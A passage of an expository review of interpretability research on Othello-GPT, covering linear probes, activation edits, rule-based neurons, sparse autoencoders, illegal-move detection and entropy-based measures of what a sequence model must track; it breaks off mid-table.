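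Part of this geometry could come from the boards used to train the probe, because neighbouring squares often have related contents. To check this, Lee and colleagues replaced Othello-GPT's activations with random codes for the same boards. Row and column distances then explained 24% of the variation in similarity between square vectors, compared with 54% for the real activations. So some of the geometry comes from the network, but a substantial part comes from the choice of boards. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself combines separate vectors for squares and colours.

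### Where edits fail

The probes are most accurate in the late layers, but editing the activations there may have no effect. Hazineh and colleagues tested this with pairs of legal moves from the same position. They ran the network on the game with one move, then edited its activations at a single layer so that the probe's output matched the board after the other move. If the network uses the board at that layer, its predictions should then resemble those for the other move. This happened mainly with edits in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers made almost no difference, even though the probes there were about 99.5% accurate.

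A smaller network, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could recover the board from it about as well as from the first layer of the full-size network. But editing the encoded board did not produce the expected moves. Hazineh and colleagues conclude that the one-layer network encodes the board without using it. A network with four layers and one head per layer responded to edits much like the full-size one.

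The edits may also have failed because they came too late. After a network's only layer, just the unembedding remains, and a linear map cannot work out which lines enclose discs on the new board. The network may have already used the board within that layer. Edits near the end of the eight-layer network have the same problem. These failures show that the probe can find a board at a point where changing it no longer affects the moves, but they do not show that the network never used it earlier.

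The full-size network may not always need the complete board to predict legal moves. For each position, Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest at which the network's prediction at that layer contained exactly the legal moves. From around move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, more often toward the end of the game. This also happened when the probes had to read correctly only the squares that made those moves legal.

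When few empty squares are left, the network may be able to use shortcuts, since most of those squares are likely to be legal moves. It still responds to edits of its board representation, which reduced the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112 in positions after move 30. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several mechanisms for finding legal moves, and that only some of them depend on a complete board.

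### What a high probe score proves

Some studies report probe results without interventions. Cao and colleagues, for example, trained linear probes to separate legal from illegal moves and to identify which rule a move broke, but left causal tests for later work. To interpret such results, we need to know how much we can conclude from a high probe score alone.

One concern is that the probe may be too powerful. *Excess Separability* (2026) explains that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property that is computable from the input, and the Othello board is such a property. If the activations preserve the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could work out the board from that list, even if the network had never computed a board.

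*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a check on probe results that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. Researchers assign random labels to the inputs and train the same kind of probe to predict them. They then subtract the accuracy on this control task from the accuracy on the real task, and call the difference selectivity. If the probe does nearly as well with random labels, its high score on the real task may reflect only the probe's ability to learn arbitrary patterns.

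Selectivity doesn't show how much of the answer someone could guess from simple facts about the input. In Othello, they could guess much of it, because every square named in the sequence is occupied and a recently placed disc has had little chance to flip. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measures how accurate such guesses can be and compares published results with them.

Garg places each probe score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the accuracy that a classifier can reach from a chosen set of simple facts, without access to the network. The ceiling is the accuracy possible with the full input. Garg calls the gap between them the headroom and calculates how much of it a probe recovers:

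*U* = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A probe that does no better than predicting from the simple facts scores 0. A perfect probe scores 1 if the ceiling is 1, as it is for Othello, because the moves determine the content of every square.

To set the floor, Garg trained classifiers on three increasingly detailed summaries of the game. The smallest contains only the position of the square being classified and the move number. The next adds whether one of the last four moves was on that square, which player made it, and how far the square is from the latest move. The most detailed also includes whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did and how long ago, so it describes the board as it would look if discs never flipped. Since no summary simulates flips, the remaining room for improvement over the most detailed one is the part of the board that depends on flips.

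Garg then tested Li and colleagues' released network on 1,000 random games, using eight positions from each and all 64 squares of every position. The probes and baselines used separate games for training, selection and testing. They reached the following accuracies:

| Method | Black/white/empty | Mine/theirs/empty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Most common answer | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Baseline from square and move number | 0.62 | 0.62 |
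| Baseline with recent moves added | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Baseline with disc placement added | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.892 | 0.985 |

The linear probe for black and white has an accuracy of 0.745, which is better than always guessing the most common answer but worse than a baseline that ignores flips (*U* = −0.30). One would get a similar accuracy by recognising every empty square and guessing the colour of every disc. With "mine" and "theirs" as labels, the linear probe recovers 92% of the headroom. The network therefore evidently does represent the effect of flips, but the black/white probe cannot recover it because of the exclusive-or.

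The baseline in this comparison has an advantage because Garg could choose a nonlinear classifier for it, so he repeated the test using only linear classifiers. The black/white baseline fell to 0.762, still above the probe's 0.745. He also trained a linear probe on the placement information and the network's activations together. Adding the activations left accuracy at about 0.77 for black and white, but raised it from 0.808 to 0.989 for "mine" and "theirs".

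The nonlinear black/white probe recovers only 45% of the headroom, but such a probe can probably do better. Garg trained on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than Li and colleagues used, and describes his probe accuracies as lower bounds. Li and colleagues' best probe reached 98.3% accuracy, so it recovers roughly nine-tenths of the headroom above the same 80% floor. The comparison is approximate because the test positions differ, but it suggests that their nonlinear probe also captured most of the effects of flips.

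The result also depends on the baseline. Against the simplest one, even the linear black/white probe recovers 33% of the headroom. A classifier that estimated flips with rough rules would be a stronger baseline than any of Garg's, and every probe's *U* would be lower against it. Testing whether the network computes flips exactly or only approximates them would require such a baseline. A high *U* also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads, so Garg presents the measure as a complement to interventions.

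This audit depends on knowing the rules of Othello. The rules fix the ceiling at 1, and they also let Garg leave out one operation, flipping, and attribute the remaining gap to it. When he applies the method to language models, he has to assume a value for the ceiling, because nobody can calculate how accurately a text determines the property being probed.

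## Finding the rules in individual neurons, and testing tools against them

Probes show that Othello-GPT represents the board, flipped discs included, but they don't reveal how the network computes the board from a list of squares. Researchers have therefore examined its neurons one at a time and found that many follow narrow rules about a few squares. Because the rules of Othello determine the right answers, researchers can also use the network to test how well their tools find such rules.

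### Why the network cannot replay the game

A program replays a game one move at a time. To find which discs C5 flips after E3 and D3, it needs the board after D3, which it computes from the board after E3. A transformer processes all positions in the sequence at once. In each layer, a position can read earlier positions' outputs from the previous layer, but not from the current one. If the network computed the first board in its first layer, it could compute the second board no earlier than the second layer, and so on. Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it could replay at most eight moves this way.

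Wong encountered this problem in 2025 with a network trained on a six-by-six board. Probes could read the previous board almost as accurately as the current one, which would fit a network that updates the board one move at a time. But that method would need 31 layers for a full game, and the network seemed to need only about five. A probe could identify empty squares with 99.99% accuracy within the first two layers. Colours are harder to identify because they depend on the whole chain of flips.

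Maar (2025) offers a partial explanation in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*. For each square, attention heads average the colours that earlier positions assigned to it in the previous layer. They give more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc, so the result is roughly the disc's colour after its last flip. In one game, the network had the wrong colour for a disc after the first layer, and the next attention layer corrected it using the record of a flip three moves earlier. The network can thus use the boards at different positions to improve one another over several layers, without completing any of them first.

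To test this account, Maar kept only colours, flips and an average activation in the heads' input. A probe on the heads' output then gave the same colour as it did in the unaltered network for 81.8% of occupied squares. Maar describes the circuit as a rough approximation of what the attention layers do.

### A rule for one line of squares

Besides copying old colours, the network has to work out what the latest move flipped. In 2024, Lin and colleagues traced one such calculation in their working note *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, which follows a neuron called L1N421. The name means neuron 421 in layer 1, which is the second layer because researchers number the layers from 0 to 7.

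If the latest move is A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". These four squares form a line from the edge of the board to the centre. The opponent of the player to move has just played A4, so the new disc and any discs it flips are "theirs". If A4 flips anything on this line, it flips at least B4, and C4 either flips too or is the opponent's disc at the other end of the run. Both therefore end up as "theirs". The rule needs no condition that D4 is occupied, because D4 is one of the four central squares, which are never empty.

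A layer-0 neuron that detects the move A4 pushes L1N421 to fire. Another neuron, L0N377, pushes more strongly in the opposite direction if nobody has played on B4 yet. If B4 occurs earlier in the sequence, three attention heads send a signal that keeps L0N377 silent, so L1N421 can fire. The note does not trace the corresponding check on C4.

In a sample of 50 games, L1N421 did not fire in the six where B4 or C4 was still empty when a player moved to A4. It fired in the other 44. The rule was right in 37 of these, where both discs were "theirs". It was wrong in the other seven, about one in six, where at least one disc was "mine" because the move to A4 had flipped discs along a different line. The network still reached the right answer in all seven games, by layer 4 at the latest.

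The circuit also explains only part of what happens on its own squares. At the one move the note examines in detail, the network's representation of C4 changed from undecided to "theirs", and the circuit accounts for 20–25% of that change. Two other neurons that act on the same line account for some of the rest.

Lin and colleagues' best guess is that Othello-GPT computes the board by adding up many such rules. L1N421 does not respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, so other neurons must detect it there. Probe readings for a square also often rise and fall between layers 0 and 4, as one would expect if imperfect rules conflicted. But Lin and colleagues worked out only a few circuits in detail and could not rule out that the network also uses a single compact algorithm.

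Lin and colleagues found clearer rules for the next step, from the board to the legal moves. They counted 1,036 patterns along a line that can make a move legal, although 76 start from a central square, where nobody can play. Many neurons in layers 4 to 6 each respond to a group of patterns that make the same move legal. They scored these neurons with F1, which combines how often a neuron is right when it fires with how often it fires when it should. Neurons with an F1 above 0.99 covered 75.2% of the patterns.

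In the last layer, similar neurons have the opposite effect. Switching them off raised the probability of their move by 15% on average. They may lower the probability of moves that earlier layers have raised too far, which would even out the probabilities of the legal moves.

### Describing neurons with decision trees

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) used decision trees to automate the search for rules. They trained one tree per neuron on 6,000 games. Each tree predicts its neuron's activation from the answers to at most four successive yes-or-no questions about the contents of each square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. Each path through a tree that ends in a high activation can be written as a rule.

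For example, after E3, D3, C5, White can play D6 because D6 is empty, D5 and D4 are "theirs", and D3 is "mine". Four questions, one per square, are just enough to check this. A line with three enclosed discs needs five, so a tree of this size can only approximate it.

In layer 5, the tree reproduced more than 70% of the variation in a neuron's activation (an R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. When Singh and colleagues replaced such neurons with their trees across whole layers, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, but its accuracy fell sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

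They then tested whether a neuron's effect is specific to the pattern in its rule. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns of three squares that make the move legal, one on a diagonal and one on a row or column, equally far from the centre. They randomly picked one as the target and used the other as the control. They switched off the neurons whose rules matched the target, both in positions where only the target made the move legal and in positions where only the control did. If the trees are right, the move's probability should fall much more in the first set of positions.

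The effect was clearest for the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four block:

| Drop in the move's probability | Share of target positions | Share of control positions |
|---|---:|---:|
| To below 10% of its original value | 0.344 | 0.079 |
| To below 5% | 0.239 | 0.040 |
| To below 1% | 0.077 | 0.0076 |

A near-total loss was about ten times as common when the target pattern made the move legal. With all 60 squares included, it was about four times as common, possibly because the squares around the centre share more of their neurons. The average loss of probability differed only by a factor of two.

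The neurons therefore support the moves in their rules, but usually not alone. In about two-thirds of the target positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without these neurons. Singh and colleagues conclude that their analysis is missing other mechanisms. The network's accuracy also barely changed, but accuracy is an insensitive measure here. With eight legal moves, each has a probability of about 12.5%, and a move can lose most of that and still rank above every illegal one.

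Singh and colleagues say their trees may miss several things, including rules with many conditions, and calculations that involve groups of neurons or attention heads. They also cite Maar's work as evidence of "flip" circuits, which carry changes of ownership from move to move and do not follow rules of this kind.

Maar's conclusions are more tentative. He had expected rules to explain the flips, and had found a neuron in layer 1 that fired when a new disc flipped others along one diagonal. He matched neurons to rules that specified a direction, a number of flipped discs and the disc at the end of the line. For each move, he then set every neuron to its average activation except those whose rules applied. If the rules were sufficient, a probe should still have found the right flips. In most layers, it did no better than when he set all the neurons to their averages. It did better in the late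 layers, but there his matching had left many neurons unchanged. Maar regards this as mild evidence against the rule-based account, but notes that he tested only one set of rules and may have had a bug in his code.

The two results concern different parts of the computation. The neurons that trees describe best are in layers 5 and 6, where the network picks out legal moves, whereas Maar tested how the network updates the board. There is therefore good evidence that local rules explain how the network finds legal moves, but much weaker evidence that they also explain how it updates the board.

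### Sparse autoencoders and known answers

Decision trees require a list of properties that a neuron might respond to. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so researchers often use sparse autoencoders, networks trained without labels to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

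Each *d* is a fixed direction that represents one feature, each *f* is zero or positive and measures how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant vector. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the *f*s, which pushes most of them to zero. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to something a person can name. With Othello, researchers can check this by comparing the features with the board, whereas with text they have to judge it by inspection.

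Huben and colleagues made this comparison in 2024, with discouraging results. They counted a feature as a successful detector if its AUROC was above 0.9. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Linear probes met this standard for 180 combinations of a square and its content, but the autoencoder's features did so for only nine, all of them empty squares. Later changes to the training and the choice of layer raised the number to 33. The network was also a poor replication of Othello-GPT. It was trained on 640,000 games, and about 5% of its predictions were illegal.

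The penalty itself may discourage features for single squares. If neighbouring discs often have the same owner, one feature for the whole run is penalized less than a separate feature for each disc.

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used known board properties to define two scores for autoencoders. For coverage, they found the single feature that best detected each property and averaged the F1 scores. For board reconstruction, they selected features that were right about some property at least 95% of the time, filled in the board from those that were active, and calculated the F1 of the result. They trained more than 500 autoencoders each on Li and colleagues' network and a chess network.

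The best Othello autoencoders scored 0.52 for coverage and 0.95 for reconstruction. An autoencoder trained on a network with random weights reached only 0.27 and 0.08, so the high reconstruction score depends on what Othello-GPT learned. The gap between 0.52 and 0.95 suggests that information about one square is often spread over several features, each of which is reliable when active but misses some cases.

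Linear probes scored 0.99 on both measures, although their lead over the autoencoders in coverage may come partly from how coverage was scored. Cao and colleagues, who reused the scoring code, note that it averages over 192 properties, only 128 of which can score above zero, so an autoencoder's coverage of Othello cannot exceed 0.667. If the same limit applies to Karvonen and colleagues' 0.52, that score is equivalent to 0.78 on a scale that runs to 1. The limit cannot have applied to the probes, since they scored 0.99.

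Karvonen and colleagues found that their scores could separate autoencoders that standard measures rated as equal. For example, those with 8,192 features scored higher than those with 4,096. But the scores do not separate every design. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduces autoencoders that nest smaller sets of features inside larger ones. On the board-game tests, these performed about as well as four older designs when few features were active, and somewhat worse when many were. According to the paper's appendix, the chess network has only 512 dimensions, so 150 active features take up a large share of its capacity. A ranking based on such small networks may therefore not hold for a large language model.

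By these scores, probes clearly beat autoencoders. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) nevertheless prefer autoencoders in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, arguing that they separate the parts of a representation more robustly, while probes mainly find whatever helps with classification. The disagreement is partly about purpose. A probe trained on labels has an advantage when tested on those labels, but it cannot find a property nobody labelled.

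Zhang's UCLA thesis on six-by-six Othello, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, combines autoencoders with decision trees. Zhang trained the autoencoders to preserve the network's predictions, and accuracy stayed within 0.33 percentage points of the original. Poor reconstruction is therefore unlikely to be the reason a feature is hard to explain. He also trained transcoders, which are similar but replace a layer's MLP, and then fitted trees to the features using about 700 properties of the game.

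In layer 0, 58.1% of the transcoder features had a tree with an F1 above 0.99, often with a rule as simple as "nobody has played on this square". In layer 5, the last layer of this network, the share was 1.8%. For the autoencoders, it fell from 35.8% to 6.8%. The size of the decline depends heavily on the threshold. In layer 5, 71% of the transcoder features still had a tree with an F1 above 0.90, though many of those trees are too large to understand.

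Zhang also edited individual features. In one test, he swapped the activations of two features that identify the latest move. The probability of moves legal only after the real move fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, while that of a move legal only after the other move rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. Editing features that represent the board was less effective. When he switched off nine features that marked an opposing disc, the probability of a move legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.4%, but that of the moves that depended on the disc fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%. He ran all these tests on a single game, so they show that some features influence predictions, but not how many do.

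### Detecting illegal moves

The tests so far check whether a tool can find the board. Cao and colleagues test whether the activations also reveal that a move has broken the rules. They group illegal moves into three kinds: moves to occupied squares, moves that enclose nothing, and moves that only the opponent could legally make.

A linear probe trained on labelled examples separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94, so the information is easy to extract with labels. Cao and colleagues also wanted a detector that works without them.

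Their detector measures how far the residual stream after layer 5 moves from one position to the next:

*d*ₜ = ‖*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁‖.

Here *z*ₜ is the vector at move *t*, and *d*ₜ is the length of the step. The detector compares each step with the average for the same move number in legal games. It then compares the four steps starting at the suspect move with the four before it, and gives a high score if the steps have become unusually short.

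On the altered games described earlier, the detector had an AUROC of about 0.68. It was better at detecting moves that enclosed nothing (0.76) than moves to occupied squares (0.60). Cao and colleagues also measured the steps in the feature space of eight kinds of autoencoder. Several gave a higher AUROC than the raw activations, and the best, a gated autoencoder, reached about 0.75.

These scores are better than chance but too low for practical monitoring. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the detector using raw activations caught 66% of illegal moves and wrongly flagged 32% of legal ones. When Othello-GPT generates its own games, about 0.2% of moves are illegal. At that rate, about one alarm in 240 would be correct.

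Even this estimate assumes that the detector works as well on the network's own mistakes as on illegal moves that researchers inserted, an assumption the experiment did not test. The detector also needs three more moves before it can classify a suspect one, and it cannot identify which rule the move broke. The link between short steps and illegal moves is only a correlation so far.

### Whether local rules amount to a world model

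If Othello-GPT works mainly by local rules, some would say that it has no world model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version of the "surface statistics" view in which language models have many heuristics, but these rest on shallow correlations and miss the underlying structure. L1N421 seems to fit this description, since it is wrong about one time in six and useless for the same pattern one row away. Rules that work in individual positions also might not form a consistent game.

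Such a collection also falls short of the abstract, efficient model that Mitchell asks for in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. A neuron tied to A4, B4 and C4 doesn't encode the general rule for enclosing discs, which a person can apply on any line.

Under Chawla and colleagues' less demanding definition, it does not matter how the network computes the board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* takes a similar view but excludes trivial cases. A program that looked up every tic-tac-toe sequence in a table could predict the next board perfectly, but saying it had a model of the game would be unhelpful. Othello-GPT's rules differ from such a table. L1N421's rule, for example, applies in any game that meets its conditions, including games that were not in the training data, and the neuron's output combines with that of other neurons.

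The network's organisation also supports the view that it has a world model. Nanda argues that in a network with a world model, many early circuits together compute one representation and many later circuits use it. L1N421 writes to the same directions from which probes read the board, and the neurons in layers 5 and 6 respond to patterns on that board. To check for a second copy of the board, Singh and colleagues removed the directions that their probe used after layer 5 and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than chance, so the network apparently has only one linear representation of the board.

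The repetition of rules across the board may be due more to the architecture than to a failure to generalise. A program can loop over the squares, applying the same code to each, but a transformer has no such loop within a layer. Even if it had a general rule for enclosing discs, it would need separate neurons to apply that rule to 60 squares at once. A version with far fewer neurons might have to reuse more of them across squares, but the full-size Othello-GPT has little need to do so.

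Work on Sudoku suggests that local rules and a world model can coexist. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on Sudoku represents the puzzle linearly, organised by row, column and box rather than by individual cell. Local components use this representation to check the constraints, and a few neurons in the last MLP detect when only one digit is possible in a cell.

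Even if Othello-GPT computes the board entirely with local rules, it still has a world model in Chawla and colleagues' sense, though probably not in Mitchell's. A network that relies on such rules should fail differently from one that runs an exact algorithm. The rule-based network's rare illegal predictions should come mostly from positions where several rules give wrong results at once and the later layers do not correct them.

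## When a sequence requires its model to keep track of anything

Training rewards a mechanism only if it lowers the loss on the training data. If Othello-GPT's 20 million sequences had consisted of squares picked at random, without any rules, the network could have reached the lowest possible loss without tracking a board, by ignoring its input and giving every square a probability of 1/60. How much a network has to track therefore depends on the data, and we can calculate it when we know the rules.

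### How far context lowers the entropy

The entropy of the next token is the average loss of an ideal predictor. For a predictor that sees only the last *k* tokens, it is

*h*ₖ = average of −ln *P*(next token | last *k* tokens).

An ideal predictor can always ignore extra tokens, so *h*ₖ never rises as *k* grows. Sequential dependence is the total drop from *h*₀, with no context, to the value with the whole history. If *h*ₖ never drops, earlier tokens don't help with prediction.

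Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, study this curve for sequences of unlimited length. The curve settles at the entropy rate, the randomness that remains however much of the past an observer has. An observer with too little context overestimates this rate because the regularities it misses look like chance. Crutchfield and Feldman also add up the gaps between the curve and its final level. A large total means that the curve settles slowly, which indicates long-range correlations in the sequence.

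Their definitions assume that the statistics are the same everywhere in the sequence. In Othello they change as the board fills up, so a separate curve for each move number makes more sense. For the third move of a random game, we can calculate the curve by hand from the 56 legal three-move sequences. Only 20 squares can ever be legal at that point, and the entropy given only the move number is 2.85 nats. Adding White's reply to the context lowers the entropy to 1.65 nats, and adding Black's opening as well lowers it to 1.54.

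### Which facts about the past matter

We can't tell from the size of the fall what a network has to remember. If the tokens are independent, like rolls of a die, the curve is flat and the network needs only the frequency of each token.

In a Markov process, the next token depends only on the last one. Suppose a counter moves around a ring of ten digits, one step forward or back at random. One token of context lowers the entropy from ln 10 to ln 2, and more context doesn't lower it further. A table of which digits can follow each digit is enough, so even the transformer without layers described earlier could predict this sequence as well as possible.

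Predicting a lottery requires a longer memory. If a machine draws 60 numbered balls without replacement, a model that predicts the 31st ball from the last *k* draws can rule out *k* numbers, which leaves an entropy of ln(60 − *k*). The entropy falls slowly, from 4.09 nats with no draws seen to 3.40 with all 30. Every earlier draw improves the prediction, regardless of the order in which the balls came out.

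Order matters when the tokens come from a hidden state that changes as the sequence goes on. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example, a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who sees 0 and then 1 knows that the random digit comes next. An observer who sees the same digits in the opposite order cannot tell whether the 0 was the random digit or the fixed one.

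The curve can fall gradually for both the lottery and the hidden state, so it cannot distinguish them on its own. We can distinguish them by comparing the entropy given the full history with the entropy given the same tokens without their order. The difference is how much knowing the order reduces the entropy.

### Two Othello games with the same squares filled

A network needs different kinds of memory to avoid the kinds of illegal move that Cao and colleagues distinguish. It can avoid occupied squares by remembering only which moves have been played, as in the lottery. To avoid moves that flank nothing, it needs to know the colours of the discs, which depend on all the previous flips and therefore on the order of the moves. It also needs the colours to know whose turn it is, because a player passes only when they have no move that would flank anything.

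Freeborn points out that whether a move is legal depends on the discs across the whole board, not on a simple local feature of the last move. Two short games that start from the layout used by Li and colleagues show what this means for a network. In both, Black plays C5 and F3 while White plays C4 and E6, and only the order of White's moves differs.

| Moves | D4 | E5 | Black's legal replies |
|---|---|---|---|
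| C5, E6, F3, C4 | black | white | B4, C3, C6, D6, E7, F5, F6 |
| C5, C4, F3, E6 | white | black | B4, C3, C6, E3, E7 |

After C5, White's only disc is on E4. E6 would enclose the black disc on E5 between itself and E4, and C4 would enclose the one on D4 in the same way. Whichever move White plays first flips the disc it encloses. Black then plays F3, which turns E4 black, so White's other move can no longer flip the second disc. That move is still legal because C4 and E6 enclose D5 between them. The two move orders therefore produce boards that differ only in the colours of D4 and E5.

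These are the only two legal orders for these four squares. Random play produces the first once in 240 games and the second once in 360. A network that tracked which squares were full but not the order in which they were filled would have to make the same prediction for both. Its best single prediction would weight the two boards three to two. This would put 8% of its probability on the illegal E3 after the first game, and 26% on the illegal D6, F5 and F6 after the second. Tracking the order could lower its average loss over the two games by 0.21 nats, to the minimum.

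The last token happens to distinguish these two games, but if Black then plays C6 in both, the last move and the filled squares are the same even though White can reply D6 only in the second game. No such pair is shorter than four moves. When three moves can be played in two orders, as with C5, C6 and D6, both orders give the same board.

Researchers can also change how much memory the game requires by changing its rules. In one variant by Chawla and colleagues, a move is legal if it is next to a disc of the player's own colour, and flanked discs disappear instead of flipping. Players can then reuse squares, so the order of the moves affects even which squares are empty. If discs never disappeared or flipped, a model could apply the same neighbour rule by tracking only who had played where.

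### Differences that appear only later

A process can have an enormous number of hidden states that rarely affect the next token. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. Each token is a column number, and a move is legal unless that column is full. The state is therefore the number of discs in each column.

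Suppose a model ignores the game and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. On a board with 1,000 rows, a column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of states. In those states, every move the model could predict is legal. The model would therefore score nearly perfectly on a test of whether its predictions are legal, although it keeps no record of the board.

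If players choose at random among the open columns, the model's predictions in those states are optimal as well as legal. Counting discs would lower the loss only once a column had filled up, so training on this game would do very little to teach a network to count, even though the game has about 10²¹ states.

Vafa and colleagues base a stricter standard on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages. Two sequences count as equivalent if every possible continuation is legal after both or after neither. Each class of equivalent sequences is one state of the smallest machine that can recognise the legal sequences. For any two different states, then, at least one continuation is legal from one but not the other, though it may be long. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, and two states differ only in that the first column has 10 discs in one and 11 in the other, the shortest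 continuation that separates them is 990 consecutive discs in that column.

In Othello, the difference can appear much sooner. If Black opens with C5 or D6, White can reply C4 to either. The resulting boards are different, but Black's legal moves on both are B3, C3, D3, E3 and F3. If Black plays F3, White can then play D6 after the C5 opening but not after the D6 opening, because that square is already occupied. A class can also contain different boards. All full boards, for example, are equivalent whatever their colours, because no moves can follow.

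Vafa and colleagues define the interior of two states as the set of continuations that are legal from both. The boundary contains the continuations that are legal from the first state but become illegal from the second only at their last token. "F3, D6" is on the boundary between the two Othello boards. A model's boundary consists of the continuations it accepts after one sequence and rejects after another. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every token more than a minimum probability, which the experiments set at 1%. This threshold suits Othello because even with 24 legal moves, each should get about 4%.

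The compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same state. The true boundary between them is empty, so the model's should be too. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the model after the first sequence and check whether it also accepts them after the second. The pair fails if the model rejects any of them. Since 30 samples can miss a discrepancy, the score is an upper limit.

The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and compares the true boundary between those states with the model's. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first sequence and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the model's boundary that is legal after the first sequence and illegal after the second. The Connect-4 model that always predicts 1/7 treats all sequences alike, so it passes every compression test but has zero recall.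 A model that treated every sequence as a separate case would fail the compression tests instead.

The length of the continuations can make a large difference to a network's score. One network that Vafa and colleagues trained on random routes through Manhattan's streets had a compression score of 100% with single-token continuations but 50% with longer ones. The Othello-GPT trained on random play does well on both tests even with complete continuations.

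### Boards with the same legal moves

Each prediction concerns only the next move, so a transformer might not need to compute the whole board at every move. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and can use earlier tokens only through its stored state, so it has to store whatever may matter later. A transformer can attend to all earlier moves, so it could compute just enough of the board to find the current legal moves, then start again from the move list at the next turn.

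Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for signs of such a shortcut in five kinds of network, including a 12-layer transformer trained on 20 million games. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network (trained it further) on 100 labelled sequences, and recorded its predictions for other sequences. They repeated this 100 times with new labels each time. If a network relies on the board when it learns a new task, its predictions should always agree for two sequences that lead to the same board and be unrelated for two that lead to different boards.

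A network could also succeed by detecting that two sequences contain the same moves in different orders. To prevent this, the researchers used 210 openings that all consist of the same ten moves and lead to the same board, along with the shorter sequences that begin each one. They scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

The pretrained transformer scored 0.703 for giving the same board the same prediction and 0.624 for telling different boards apart. A transformer fine-tuned from random weights scored 0.708 and 0.843. By this measure, pretraining on Othello did not increase the network's tendency to rely on the board, and it made the network worse at telling boards apart.

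The researchers then split the pairs of different boards according to whether they had the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 for the rest, and the other four networks also scored lower for the first group. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board. Its boards often contained errors, but the legal moves on them frequently matched those on the true board. The researchers conclude that the networks often recover "enough of" the board to calculate the legal next moves.

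The gap is real but explains little of the transformer's poor score. The transformer scores 0.624 on all pairs of different boards and 0.625 on pairs with different legal moves, so pairs with the same legal moves must make up only about 1% of the total. Most of the failures are therefore between boards that the network needs to distinguish to predict the next move. Boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common, which could make them harder for any network to separate. The split covers only pretrained networks, so it can't test this.

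Other results in the same paper suggest that pretraining does teach the transformer about the whole board. When the researchers fine-tuned it to predict which colour had more discs, it was 95.6% accurate, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that started from random weights. The answer depends on every disc, including those with no effect on the next move. This advantage would be hard to explain if the network had learned only to list the legal moves.

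Fine-tuning may also damage what it is supposed to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2025 study's experiment on planetary orbits, in which a fine-tuned network had failed to recover Newton's law of gravitation. They found that fine-tuning changed the network's deeper layers so that it discarded speed and distance and relied on constants such as mass. A linear probe on the unchanged network recovered the inverse-square law, with correlations above 0.90 on new kinds of orbits, while fine-tuning could reduce the correlation to about 0.05. They did not test Othello networks, but the objection applies to any measurement that alters the weights. But a probe cannot show whether a network will use the information when it learns something new, which the 2025 study was designed to measure.

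### Why the probes still find the whole board

Linear probes read Othello-GPT's board with 99.6% accuracy, so the network almost certainly keeps information about some squares that are irrelevant to the next move. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* explains why training preserves this information. The loss can affect how a network represents a square at a given position in the sequence in three ways. The direct way is through the prediction at that position, but this accounts only for squares that affect the next legal moves. The second is pre-caching, in which the representation develops because later positions can attend to it and use it to improve their predictions. The third is circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a circuit that develops at positions where a square matters also runs at positions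 where it doesn't.

After C5 and C4, for example, whether Black opened with C5 or D6 does not matter for predicting Black's next move, but it does for predicting White's reply. In many other games, the contents of C5 and D6 affect the legal moves immediately.

The researchers estimated how much each of the three contributed by retraining an Othello network and splitting each weight update into the corresponding parts. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the influence on a square's representation, in the paper's own units.

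| Source of influence | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
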